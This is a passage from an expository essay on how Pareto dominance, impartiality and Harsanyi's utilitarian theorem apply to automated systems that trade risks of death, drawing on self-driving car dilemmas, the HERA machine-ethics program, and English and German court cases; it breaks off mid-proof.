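# Pareto and utilitarian criteria for machines that must trade lives against each other

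## The choice a machine has to make when someone will be harmed

Pareto and utilitarian criteria are rules for ranking options that affect several people. A Pareto criterion ranks one option above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A utilitarian criterion ranks options by their total welfare, so a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Economists and moral philosophers developed both kinds of rule long before anyone applied them to machines. They are now relevant to automated systems whose choices affect who is at risk of dying.

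A system of this kind has a fixed set of options, each of which endangers different people with different probabilities. People set the rule for choosing in advance, and the system applies it to every similar case. Philosophers have mostly discussed collisions, in which a vehicle that cannot stop in time can brake or steer, and the choice changes the risks to the pedestrian ahead, the cyclist alongside and the passenger inside. Transplant agencies routinely face the same kind of choice. When a formula ranks patients for a donor liver, those lower on the list keep waiting, and some die before they get one. A triage score has a similar effect when an intensive care unit has more patients than beds. Chatbots fit this description less closely. A user may describe an emergency and ask whom to save, and even if nobody has written a rule for the answer, training has given the chatbot a tendency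 that shapes its answers to everyone who asks.

The choice differs from a driver's in an emergency mainly in the time available to make it. A driver has only a moment to react, and the law allows some leniency for that. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, takes up an argument by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that a manufacturer has no such excuse. The car selects its manoeuvre during the emergency, but engineers decide beforehand what it should favour, and they can take as long as they like. A mistake in their decision affects every car of that design. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls an earlier example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who in 1996 imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either always to get dying patients to hospital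 as fast as possible, even if that meant crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) uses the term "moral design problem" for the question of which values an automated vehicle's algorithm should reflect. Keeling had earlier limited the term to crashes in which harm to somebody is unavoidable, but the 2019 version also covers ordinary driving, such as how hard to brake when a pedestrian at a crossing might step out. The question extends fairly easily to a formula for ranking transplant patients.

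### The basic terms

A small case with two people, a passenger and a pedestrian, is enough to fix the vocabulary.

An *option* is one thing the system can do, such as braking in a straight line. Its *harm profile* lists what each affected person stands to lose under it. If braking leaves the passenger with a 0.01 probability of death and the pedestrian with 0.20, the harm profile of braking is (0.01, 0.20). A fuller profile would also include injuries, since the standard definition of risk that *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* cites combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The entries are estimates, and they depend on who makes them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle that cuts in front of a slower car. The vehicle may calculate that the move is low-risk while the people in the slower car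 feel unsafe.

*Welfarism* is the view that one should rank options only by how well off they leave each person. A welfarist ranks two manoeuvres equally if each person would be just as well off under either, even if one manoeuvre crosses a double yellow line.

The *utilitarian rule* is to choose the option with the greatest sum of welfare. If every death counts equally and nothing else counts, this means the fewest expected deaths. For an option $a$ that affects $n$ people, one gets that number by adding up their probabilities of death:

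$$D(a) = p_1(a) + p_2(a) + \dots + p_n(a)$$

Braking, at (0.01, 0.20), has 0.21 expected deaths, and a swerve, at (0.15, 0.10), has 0.25, so braking is the better choice under the rule. But Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that utilitarianism is compatible with several ways of evaluating uncertain events, of which expected utility is only one. They compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against about 0.67), but the second has a smaller chance that anyone dies.

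One option *Pareto dominates* another if it is worse for no one and better for at least one person. For example, (0.01, 0.15) dominates (0.01, 0.20). An option is *Pareto efficient* if no available option dominates it. If braking and swerving are the only options, both are Pareto efficient, because one is safer for the passenger and the other is safer for the pedestrian.

*Aggregation* means combining gains or losses to several people so that they can outweigh a gain or loss to someone else. An example is steering away from five people and towards one on the grounds that five deaths are worse than one. The utilitarian rule permits aggregation without limit, whereas the Pareto test never uses it.

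One can judge an option *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how people end up in each possible outcome. Suppose that either the passenger or the pedestrian must die, and the machine can either choose the passenger to die or toss a coin. The options have different ex ante harm profiles, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which list the passenger's and the pedestrian's probabilities of death, but exactly one person dies ex post under either option.

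A list of each person's probability of dying contains only ex ante information. The profile (0.5, 0.5) fits a coin toss that decides which of two people dies, but it also fits one that decides whether both die or both live. Expected deaths are 1 in both cases, because the sum of the probabilities doesn't depend on whether the deaths coincide. Anyone who thinks two deaths together are worse than twice one death needs information that the profile doesn't contain.

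### A running example

A vehicle has three options, which differ in how likely its passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist are to die.

| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Under option B, for instance, the passenger and the pedestrian each have a 0.35 chance of dying, and the cyclist has a 0.05 chance. The figures are fictitious and far higher than those of ordinary driving. If all nine were divided by ten thousand, they could describe three positions within a lane on an ordinary drive, and neither Pareto dominance nor the ranking by expected deaths would change.

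The table does not show whether any of the deaths would occur together, who caused the danger, or what traffic law requires. Welfarists consider the last two irrelevant in themselves, but many critics of welfarism disagree.

### The objection that vehicles will never meet such cases

Engineers in particular have doubted that a car will ever face a choice like this. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes". Keeling reports a more general argument from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car going fast enough to be in one probably lacks the control to choose who is harmed. Writing for a general audience, Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and says the hard questions arise in mundane ones,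 such as crosswalks and the design of the traffic system.

Davnall considers the physics of a properly serviced car that detects an imminent collision and will hit something whether or not it swerves. Braking and steering both use the limited grip between tyre and road, so a car that swerves can brake less and hits at a higher speed. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, whose figures Davnall cites, found a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h to be more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. If the combined force of braking and steering exceeds the grip available, the car skids. A car that spins is less likely to hit head-on, and side impacts are much deadlier for the people inside.

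The car also cannot easily gather enough information to justify a swerve, because its sensors view a crowd from the side and may miss anyone standing behind the front row. Davnall concludes from these limits that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. This conclusion covers crashes that involve a single vehicle. A truck coming head-on is a harder case, since even a complete stop does little to soften the collision. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also settles on braking as the default, and adds that current systems cannot always determine how many people are involved.

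Keeling calls the general form of this objection the Not Going to Happen Argument. It is directed at *trolley cases*, named after the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In a trolley case, the vehicle has two possible actions with known consequences, and at least two parties have interests that it cannot jointly satisfy. The argument's first premise is that trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when harm is unavoidable and the question is who should bear it. The second is that automated vehicles will not encounter such dilemmas. Its conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to the moral design problem.

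The usual response is to give a plausible example, such as a bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. Keeling accepts the factual premise but rejects the inference. The inference depends on a further premise, that a type of case is relevant only if vehicles will really encounter it, which Keeling holds is false. Keeling compares these cases to ideal gases, which do not exist, although the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, accurately describes how pressure, volume and temperature vary together in a broad class of real gases. An idealised collision can likewise isolate how one property of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

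Julian de Freitas and two colleagues wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling reads this as the claim that nothing but harm matters, and imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates, it will hit and kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. If only harm matters, the car must accelerate. Keeling assumes that braking is at least permissible, in which case something besides the amount of harm matters, plausibly the difference between doing harm and allowing it. One can dispute that braking is permissible, but the rarity of the scene would be an odd reason to do so.

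The gas comparison is weaker than the logical point because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody has a comparable measurement for moral judgements. Keeling expresses only a "not unreasonable hope" that what holds in ideal cases carries over to noisier ones.

Certainty may also be the wrong thing to idealise away from. Nyholm and Smids have argued that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk. The vehicle does not know which of several possible worlds $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$ is the actual one. An act leads to an outcome $x_i$ in each world, a function $u$ gives the moral value of each outcome, and $cr$ gives the vehicle's degree of belief in each world. The best-known rule is to choose the act with the highest

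$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Trolley cases help only to fill in $u$, and we need $u$ with or without risk. Davnall denies that values and risks can be separated so neatly, using an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small chance that somebody will die during construction. Describing this as trading lives for sport misstates the decision, which is largely about how much to spend on safety. The dispute matters for the coin toss above, where picking the passenger outright and tossing a coin both lead to one death in every outcome, so a $u$ that counts only deaths cannot distinguish them. Keeling's model can distinguish them, but only because it defines outcomes broadly enough to include the kind of act that led to them.

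Keeling does accept that there is a decisive objection to one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the acts that are permissible in it. These algorithms presuppose that the car knows how many people are in the collision and how likely each is to survive, and they rely on explicit rules that fit poorly with how engineers build driving software. The objection would be equally decisive against running the table of options A, B and C inside a car, but the table is still useful for finding out what a rule commits its author to.

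### Planners without an explicit rule

If the sceptics are right and the car should simply brake, the impact falls on whoever is in front, however many they are, and people on the pavement are spared. Braking therefore distributes risk, and in defending it as the least risky option overall, Davnall is already comparing harms to different people. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a default that protects bystanders more explicitly: a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, contains a similar rule. As Hölzer describes it, a car may steer out of an imminent crash only if steering is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, causes no other collision in its path, and does not force another vehicle to slow unmanageably.

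A self-driving car will behave in some way when a collision is unavoidable, whether by design or as a by-product of its other rules, so leaving the case out of the software does not avoid the choice. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes discusses responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping distance around a vehicle. These rules would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them, but they contain no instructions for an unavoidable one. Gerdes would rather decide the behaviour deliberately, by having the car do all it can to avoid the person who broke the rules of the road without involving anyone else. This approach also assigns risk, based on who created the danger.

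A self-driving car distributes most risk during ordinary driving, far from any emergency. When it drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from one brings it closer to the other. Krügel and Uhl mention a Google patent for this adjustment. The risk in a single pass is tiny, but it adds up. If passing at a given distance carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the cyclist, and moving closer doubles it, then over a hundred million passes the move kills ten more cyclists on average, which has to be weighed against any lives it saves on the truck's side.

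*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an expert group of the European Commission, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management, partly because it is hard to say exactly when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma. The experts ask how the remaining crashes will be distributed among categories of road user, and recommend that no category should face greater risk than under conventional driving. Reducing the total number of crashes would not guarantee this. Hölzer warns that a system optimised to reduce crashes could shift danger from the people inside vehicles to the more vulnerable people outside them.

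## The Pareto test and how far it decides

To apply the Pareto test, one compares the available options two at a time, person by person, and deletes every option that another dominates. The Pareto efficient options are left. With $p_i(a)$ for person $i$'s probability of death under option $a$, option $a$ dominates option $b$ if

$$p_i(a) \le p_i(b)\ \text{for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad p_j(a) < p_j(b)\ \text{for at least one } j$$

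Of the vehicle's three options, A (0.05, 0.60, 0.00) and C (0.05, 0.70, 0.10) give the passenger the same risk, but the pedestrian and the cyclist are safer under A, so the test eliminates C. A and B conflict because the passenger is safer under A and the pedestrian is safer under B. B and C conflict in the same way, so C would remain if A were not an option. The test leaves A and B and does not rank them.

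The test requires knowing which option is safer for each person, but not by how much, and it doesn't require comparing the passenger's death with the pedestrian's. However, it often fails to decide. If each of $n$ people is equally likely to be safer under either of two options, independently of everyone else, the chance that the same option is safer for all of them is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 1/4 for three people and 1/512 for ten. Real risks are correlated (hard braking tends to help everyone in front of the car), so agreement is more common than this, but it still gets rarer as more people are involved. Checking a few manoeuvres takes little computation, but the amount can grow quickly when the options are whole plans made up of many actions.

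### Dominance in software

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) turned a test of this kind into a program called HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". HERA belongs to the field of machine ethics. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 systems in this field that researchers had built or described in enough detail to build.

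In a HERA model, each action and consequence is a variable that is either true or false. Equations link causes to effects, and consequences have whole-number utilities, positive for good ones and negative for bad ones. The modeller also lists what the agent intends by each action. The program works out the consequences of each action and then applies several ethical principles separately.

In the trolley case, a bystander can throw a switch ($a_1$) or refrain. The death of the one person is $c_1$ and the death of the five is $c_2$:

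$$c_1 := a_1 \qquad c_2 := \neg a_1$$

The deaths have utilities of −1 and −5, and their absence counts as +1 and +5. Throwing the switch has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, while refraining has a total of 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian principle permits only throwing it.

In HERA, one option dominates another if it has all of the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. This comparison doesn't require adding up consequences. The Pareto principle permits every option that no other option dominates. In the trolley case, the one person survives only if the bystander refrains, and the five survive only if the bystander acts. Neither option dominates the other, so the principle permits both.

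The second case is a boat that is sinking under the weight of four people. If the crew throw the biggest one overboard, the other three will live. Here $a_1$ is throwing him overboard, $c_1$ is the sinking of the boat, $c_2$ is his death, and $c_3$ is the death of the other three:

$$c_1 := \neg a_1 \qquad c_2 := a_1 \lor c_1 \qquad c_3 := c_1$$

The biggest man dies whether or not he is thrown overboard. If he is not, three other people die too, so throwing him overboard dominates refraining and is the only option the Pareto principle permits.

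HERA also includes the principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end but not as a means to it. The principle permits the crew to throw the man in the boat overboard because, under HERA's test of causation, an action causes a death only if the death would not have happened without it. The man would have drowned anyway, so the crew do not count as causing his death. In a third case, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The principle forbids this lie because the false belief is bad and is the robot's means of making him healthy.

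| Case and action | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Trolley: refrain | forbidden | not applicable | permitted |
| Boat: throw the man overboard | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Boat: refrain | forbidden | not applicable | forbidden |
| Lie: tell it | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Lie: refrain | forbidden | not applicable | permitted |

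The "not applicable" entries appear because Lindner and colleagues chose to model refraining as having no direct consequences. They are not quite consistent about this, since in their text they describe refraining as permissible in the trolley and lying cases. They also cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflicted in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult.

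HERA's dominance differs slightly from the Pareto test on harm profiles because it compares consequences and its models contain no people. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The lie affects only Mr Smith. If good health matters more to him than a false belief, as the utilities of +5 and −1 imply, a welfarist would say he is better off with the lie, and a person-by-person test would favour it. HERA finds no dominance because it treats a harm and a benefit as separate entries that cannot offset each other, even when the same person receives both.

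Treating the deaths of the five as a single variable raises another problem, because the verdict then depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Suppose a different switch would kill only four of the same five people. That option is plainly better, person by person, than letting all five die. But HERA finds dominance only if the modeller enters five individual deaths, not if the modeller enters "only four die" and "all five die" as separate consequences.

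The size of a harm also makes no difference to the Pareto test. Lindner and colleagues discuss a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong about a robot that must either kill three people or bake them a cake, and does not know which is good. In the version where both are bad, with killing valued at −3 and baking at −1, the Pareto principle permits the killing, because baking the cake has a bad consequence that killing the three people lacks.

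### The restricted Pareto principle

The Pareto test decides the boat case because, in the model, the crew can throw only one particular person overboard. If they could throw any of the four, there would be four options, each killing someone who survives under the other three, and none would dominate the rest. In 2018 Keeling used a similar difference between two English judgments to derive a rule for self-driving cars.

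In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (High Court, 1884), two sailors stood trial for killing a ship's boy for food. When they killed him, they were adrift with him and a third man in an open boat and had gone seven days without food and five without water. Lord Coleridge held that necessity was no defence to murder. He asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" and saw no more need to kill the boy than one of the men.

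The Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) concerned newborn twins whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs were almost useless, and Jodie's heart kept both of them alive through a shared artery. If surgeons separated the twins, Mary would die within minutes and Jodie would probably have a fairly normal life. If they did not, Jodie's heart would eventually fail and both would die. The parents refused consent, but the court allowed the operation.

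In *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*, Brooke (2015), one of the three judges, describes how they reached that result by different routes. Lord Justice Ward thought the doctors could defend Jodie against the fatal threat Mary posed, even though Mary was completely innocent. Lord Justice Robert Walker held that Mary's death was not the purpose of the surgery. Brooke relied on necessity, so he had to explain why *Dudley and Stephens* did not rule it out. He answered that Mary was "self-designated" for an early death, so nobody had to compare the value of two lives. In the judgment he also gave the example of a pilotless aircraft that is out of fuel and heading for a town. Those on board will die in any event, and bringing the plane down on waste ground does not require anyone to select victims.

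Keeling sees a difference in Pareto efficiency between the two cases. On the sailors' boat, killing any one of the four might have saved the other three, so several options were efficient, whereas separation was the only efficient option for the twins. This difference leads to the *restricted Pareto principle*, which applies where harm to somebody is unavoidable and the choice is about who bears it. If exactly one option is Pareto efficient in such a case, choosing it is justified, other things being equal. Keeling offered the principle as an alternative to Filippo Santoni de Sio's reading of the same cases, which rests partly on a bystander's right to life.

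The principle gives only a sufficient condition, so it leaves open what is justified when several options are efficient. It also covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because if a finite list contains only one efficient option, that option dominates all the others, and no one would be safer under any other option. The principle would apply to the vehicle with options A, B and C only if the vehicle had a fourth option that exposed each person to no more than the lowest risk they face under any of the three, which is (0.05, 0.35, 0.00).

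In Keeling's example, a self-driving car rounds a blind bend on a narrow country road and meets a speeding car. If it brakes, its passenger and the other driver will most likely both die. If it swerves off the road, the passenger will most likely die but the other driver will live. Suppose we treat the likely deaths as certain and write 1 for a death and 0 for survival, listing the passenger first. Braking is then (1, 1) and swerving is (1, 0). Swerving dominates braking because it is better for the other driver and no worse for the passenger, so the manufacturer may program the car to swerve.

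Keeling argues that people with different moral theories can accept the Pareto test. Utilitarians can, because a dominating option always has a greater sum of welfare. For contractualists, Keeling uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, on which an act is permissible if it follows a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, without adding her complaint to anyone else's. The passenger has no complaint about swerving, since braking would not help her. The driver can object to braking, even if his speeding caused the danger, because swerving would save him and leave no one else worse off.

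The deontological case is about killing and letting die. On Frances Kamm's account, a victim of killing loses a life that he would have had independently of the killer. The passenger would have died anyway, so Keeling concludes that the principle never justifies killing anyone. It also never requires a programmer to weigh the value of one life against another's.

Keeling doesn't claim that these arguments are conclusive, and the deontological one is the weakest. Swerving is an act, and it creates a new danger beside the road. Kamm associates both features with killing. Ward also took a different view of the twins. He compared the operation to a lethal injection, which hastens a death already coming, and he allowed the operation even though he accepted that the doctors would be killing Mary.

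### If the doomed person has a small chance

Suppose that braking gives the passenger a 2% chance of survival. The risks of death for the passenger and the driver are now (0.98, 1) for braking and still (1, 0) for swerving. Swerving would save the driver and remove only the passenger's 2% chance. But because braking is better for the passenger, both options are Pareto efficient and the restricted principle no longer applies.

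Little has changed for a utilitarian, because swerving still reduces expected deaths, from 1.98 to 1. The change weakens the other two arguments more. The passenger now has a complaint, although a contractualist may well think the driver's is stronger. Swerving also takes away a chance of survival she would otherwise have had, whereas before everyone could agree to it because nobody was giving anything up.

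Exact ties of this kind will be rare. Option A eliminates C only because the passenger's risk is 0.05 under both. If the passenger's estimated risk under A were 0.051, C would be efficient again, even though it is worse than A by 0.10 for both the pedestrian and the cyclist. A vehicle's estimates will not be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so noise could often decide whether one option dominates another.

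An engineer could try to fix this by ignoring small differences, so that one option might beat another if it raises nobody's risk by more than 0.02 and lowers somebody's by more than 0.02. This would restore the verdict in favour of swerving, but it would also allow risk to be shifted from one person to another in small steps. Suppose the passenger's risk is 0 and the driver's is 0.90, and each step raises the passenger's risk by 0.02 and lowers the driver's by 0.03. Each new option beats the last, and after thirty steps the passenger's risk of death is 0.60 and the driver's is 0. Yet if the rule were applied directly to the first and last options, it would rank neither above the other. Keeling suspects that similar moral arguments would support a version of the principle for incomplete information, but a version with a tolerance would need an argument for making some people worse off.

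### The months that Mary lost

Whether Re A fits the principle depends on what counts as a harm. If all that counts is whether each twin dies, and not when, separation is better for Jodie and no worse for Mary. HERA's boat model makes the same simplification by using one variable for the man's death, whether he goes overboard now or drowns later.

According to the judgment's estimate, the twins would live three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, if they stayed joined. Separation would take that time from Mary. If those months were worth anything to her, she was better off joined, and both options were Pareto efficient.

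The judges disagreed about whether Mary would lose by the operation. Mr Justice Johnson, who first heard the case, found that her remaining months would be worth nothing to her and would seriously disadvantage her. On appeal, Ward rejected that finding. He held that Mary's life had its own value and that the operation was against her best interests because it would end that life early. Brooke also concluded that it was not in her interests. Robert Walker was the only appeal judge who thought it was, because longer life offered her nothing except possible pain and discomfort. Keeling's reading therefore holds if we accept Robert Walker's view or Johnson's, but the majority of the Court of Appeal held that Mary would lose by the operation.

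Ward justified the loss by weighing Jodie's prospect of a full life against "an acceleration of certain death for Mary", and he found the balance heavily in Jodie's favour. He insisted that he was comparing what the treatment could do for each child, not the worth of their lives. But he still let a gain to one child outweigh a loss to the other, which the Pareto test never does. Brooke's reasoning also included a comparison, because one of the three requirements for necessity he adopted from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen is that the evil inflicted must not be disproportionate to the evil avoided. An option that was better for somebody and worse for nobody would inflict no evil to measure.

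Brooke also thought the law should allow for necessity where dominance is doubtful. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank at Zeebrugge, a young man froze on a rope ladder that was the only way out for dozens of people in the water. After ten minutes an army corporal ordered them to push him off. Nothing in the story implies that the man would have died if left there. As with Mary, nobody had to select him as the victim, because he was already in the way. Keeling says only that Pareto efficiency was one salient feature of Brooke's distinction, and the ladder case suggests that it was not the essential one. The head-on collision fits the principle better than Re A does, since swerving shortens the passenger's life by a few seconds at most.

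### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

In 2005 Germany enacted a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that was going to be used to kill people, if nothing else could stop it. If the passengers will die in any case, the harm profiles for the passengers and the people on the ground are the same as in the head-on collision, (1, 1) for doing nothing and (1, 0) for shooting. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void, partly because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in such an emergency, and partly because the provision violated the right to life and human dignity wherever innocent people were on board.

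The court rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, for two reasons. First, it will usually be impossible to establish this reliably. A pilots' association had testified that interceptors can learn only vague information even in ideal weather, and that the hijackers' aims generally remain a matter of speculation until the end. This is the same problem as the 2% chance. Second, even with perfect information, the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it is left. By shooting the plane down, the state would treat the passengers as mere objects in an operation to rescue other people.

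The court had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that was unmanned or carried only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up their plan. A harm profile does not record who is responsible for the danger.

These conclusions are hard to reconcile with the principles above. Brooke thought that bringing down an aircraft full of doomed people could be justified. HERA's Pareto principle would go further and forbid *not* shooting, because the hijacking has the same causal structure as the sinking boat. Keeling's principle would justify shooting, other things being equal, but the German legislature is not allowed to authorise it.

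A defender of Keeling could reply that the agreement was meant to hold only when other things are equal, and that dignity is one of those things. That saves the principle, but the agreement then no longer includes deontologists who accept the court's reasoning. The court's claim that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others" is also open to question. The rescue requires destroying the plane and would work just as well if the plane were empty, so a believer in double effect could regard the passengers' deaths as a side effect.

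The Federal Constitutional Court was also ruling on a statute, and it left open how the criminal law should judge someone who gave the order anyway. This could help a pilot or a minister who has to decide in the moment. It helps a car manufacturer less, because a crash program, like a statute, authorises a type of action in advance. A manufacturer might do better to rely on consent. The court dismissed as fiction the idea that people who board a plane agree to be shot down, but a car buyer could read and accept a rule for cases in which swerving would leave her no worse off.

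### Adding impartiality

The Pareto test does not rank one death as better than five if the one person is not among the five. In the trolley case with six people, throwing the switch gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and refraining gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where 1 means that the person dies. The first person is safer if the bystander refrains, so throwing the switch does not dominate refraining.

Suppose it makes no moral difference which person occupies which position. Then refraining is exactly as bad as a profile in which the first and last people have swapped places, so that the first person lives and the other five die. Throwing the switch dominates that profile, because it is the same for the first and last people and better for the four in between. So throwing the switch is better than refraining.

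A quicker way to get this result is to sort each profile from the highest risk to the lowest and apply the Pareto test to the sorted lists. Economists call this *Suppes-Sen dominance*, after Patrick Suppes, who introduced the idea in *Some formal models of grading principles* (1966), and Amartya Sen, who developed it. If all the deaths are certain and equally bad, it can rank any two options for the same group of people, because each sorted list is a row of ones followed by zeros, and the list with fewer ones is better. In these cases, the rule "minimise the number of deaths" therefore follows from the Pareto test and impartiality, without any adding. Philosophers who deny that the numbers matter have to object to the swap.

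The sorted test also requires more information than the plain one. It has to rank a given risk to the passenger as worse than a smaller risk to the pedestrian, which is straightforward only if their deaths would be equally bad. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers review assumptions of this kind and how they determine what information a social ranking may use.

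Impartiality also makes the passenger's 2% chance irrelevant. Braking, at (0.98, 1), becomes (1, 0.98) once sorted, and swerving, at (1, 0), dominates it. The sorted list does not record whose chance was lost, which contractualists and deontologists may consider a defect, since they care about what each person could say for herself. Sorting does not settle the case of the twins if Mary's months count, because the worse-off twin has a few months if they stay joined and almost nothing if surgeons separate them, while the better-off twin has far more after separation.

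For the vehicle, the sorted profiles are:

| Option | Highest risk | Middle risk | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A still dominates C, now with a lower risk in all three positions, so a slight error in the passenger's figure would no longer change that result. A and B remain unranked because the person in most danger is better off under B, while those in the other two positions are better off under A. A has fewer expected deaths, 0.65 against 0.75, but preferring it for that reason requires an argument for adding up risks to different people.

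## How Harsanyi's theorem leads from unanimity to a sum of welfare

The best-known argument for adding up risks to different people starts from the Pareto test. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. By then, followers of Pareto had largely discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe Harsanyi as going against the prevailing view. Utilitarian philosophers had not justified the sum either. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but gave no reason for summing. Harsanyi showed that anyone who accepts the standard theory of choice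 under risk and applies the Pareto test to risky options must rank those options by a sum.

### What the theorem assumes

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every manoeuvre open to the vehicle is a lottery in this sense. The theorem concerns several rankings of the same lotteries: one for each person, according to how good the lotteries are for that person, and one overall ranking. (Harsanyi spoke of preferences, but Greaves and others restate the theorem in terms of what is better for people.)

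The first assumption is that each person's ranking obeys expected utility theory, and the second is that the overall ranking does too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms behind that theory:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if lottery X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, then X is no worse than Z.
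- *Independence*: if one lottery is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery. If braking is better than swerving, then braking with a 10% chance of a burst tyre is better than swerving with a 10% chance of the same burst tyre.
- *Continuity*: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble between them is worse. Death therefore cannot be infinitely bad, since a small enough risk of it must be worth taking for a modest gain.

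Given these axioms, one can measure how good each outcome is for a person. If death has utility 0 and an unharmed life has utility 1, a permanent limp has utility $p$ when having it for certain is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a chance $p$ of no harm and a chance $1-p$ of death. For example, the limp has utility 0.95 if that gamble has a 5% chance of death. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for a temperature scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not. The utility of a lottery is its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

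The third assumption is the *ex ante Pareto principle*. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The dominance test on the vehicle's harm profiles is a special case of this principle, with death as the only harm.

From these assumptions it follows that there are positive weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher value of

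$$W = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n$$

where $u_i$ is the lottery's expected utility for person $i$. Harsanyi's original version needed only the part of the Pareto principle that deals with ties: if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. Mongin (1994) states it in this form. The ties alone are enough for a weighted sum, but they leave open whether some weights are zero or negative.

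### Why the ranking has to be a sum

The proof is short for two people, and this version adapts one by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who use fruit instead of injuries. Let $W(x, y)$ be the overall value of an outcome in which the passenger has utility $x$ and the pedestrian has utility $y$. Let $W(0,0) = 0$ if both die and $W(1,1) = 1$ if both are unharmed.

Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives $(x, y)$ and tails kills both people. In the second, heads gives $(x, 0)$, so that only the pedestrian dies, and tails gives $(0, y)$, so that only the passenger dies. In either toss the passenger has a one-half chance of $x$ and a one-half chance of death, so the tosses are equally good for her. They are equally good for the pedestrian for the same reason. By the ex ante Pareto principle, they are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory,

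$$\tfrac12 W(x,y) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(x,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,y)$$

and because $W(0,0)$ is zero, $W(x,y) = W(x,0) + W(0,y)$. The overall value has split into a part for each person.

Now consider the passenger's part. By the definition of utility, $x$ for certain is exactly as good for her as a chance $x$ of an unharmed life and a chance $1-x$ of death. If the pedestrian dies in any case, it makes no difference to him which of these she gets. So the two are equally good overall, and

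$$W(x,0) = x\,W(1,0) + (1-x)\,W(0,0) = x\,W(1,0)$$

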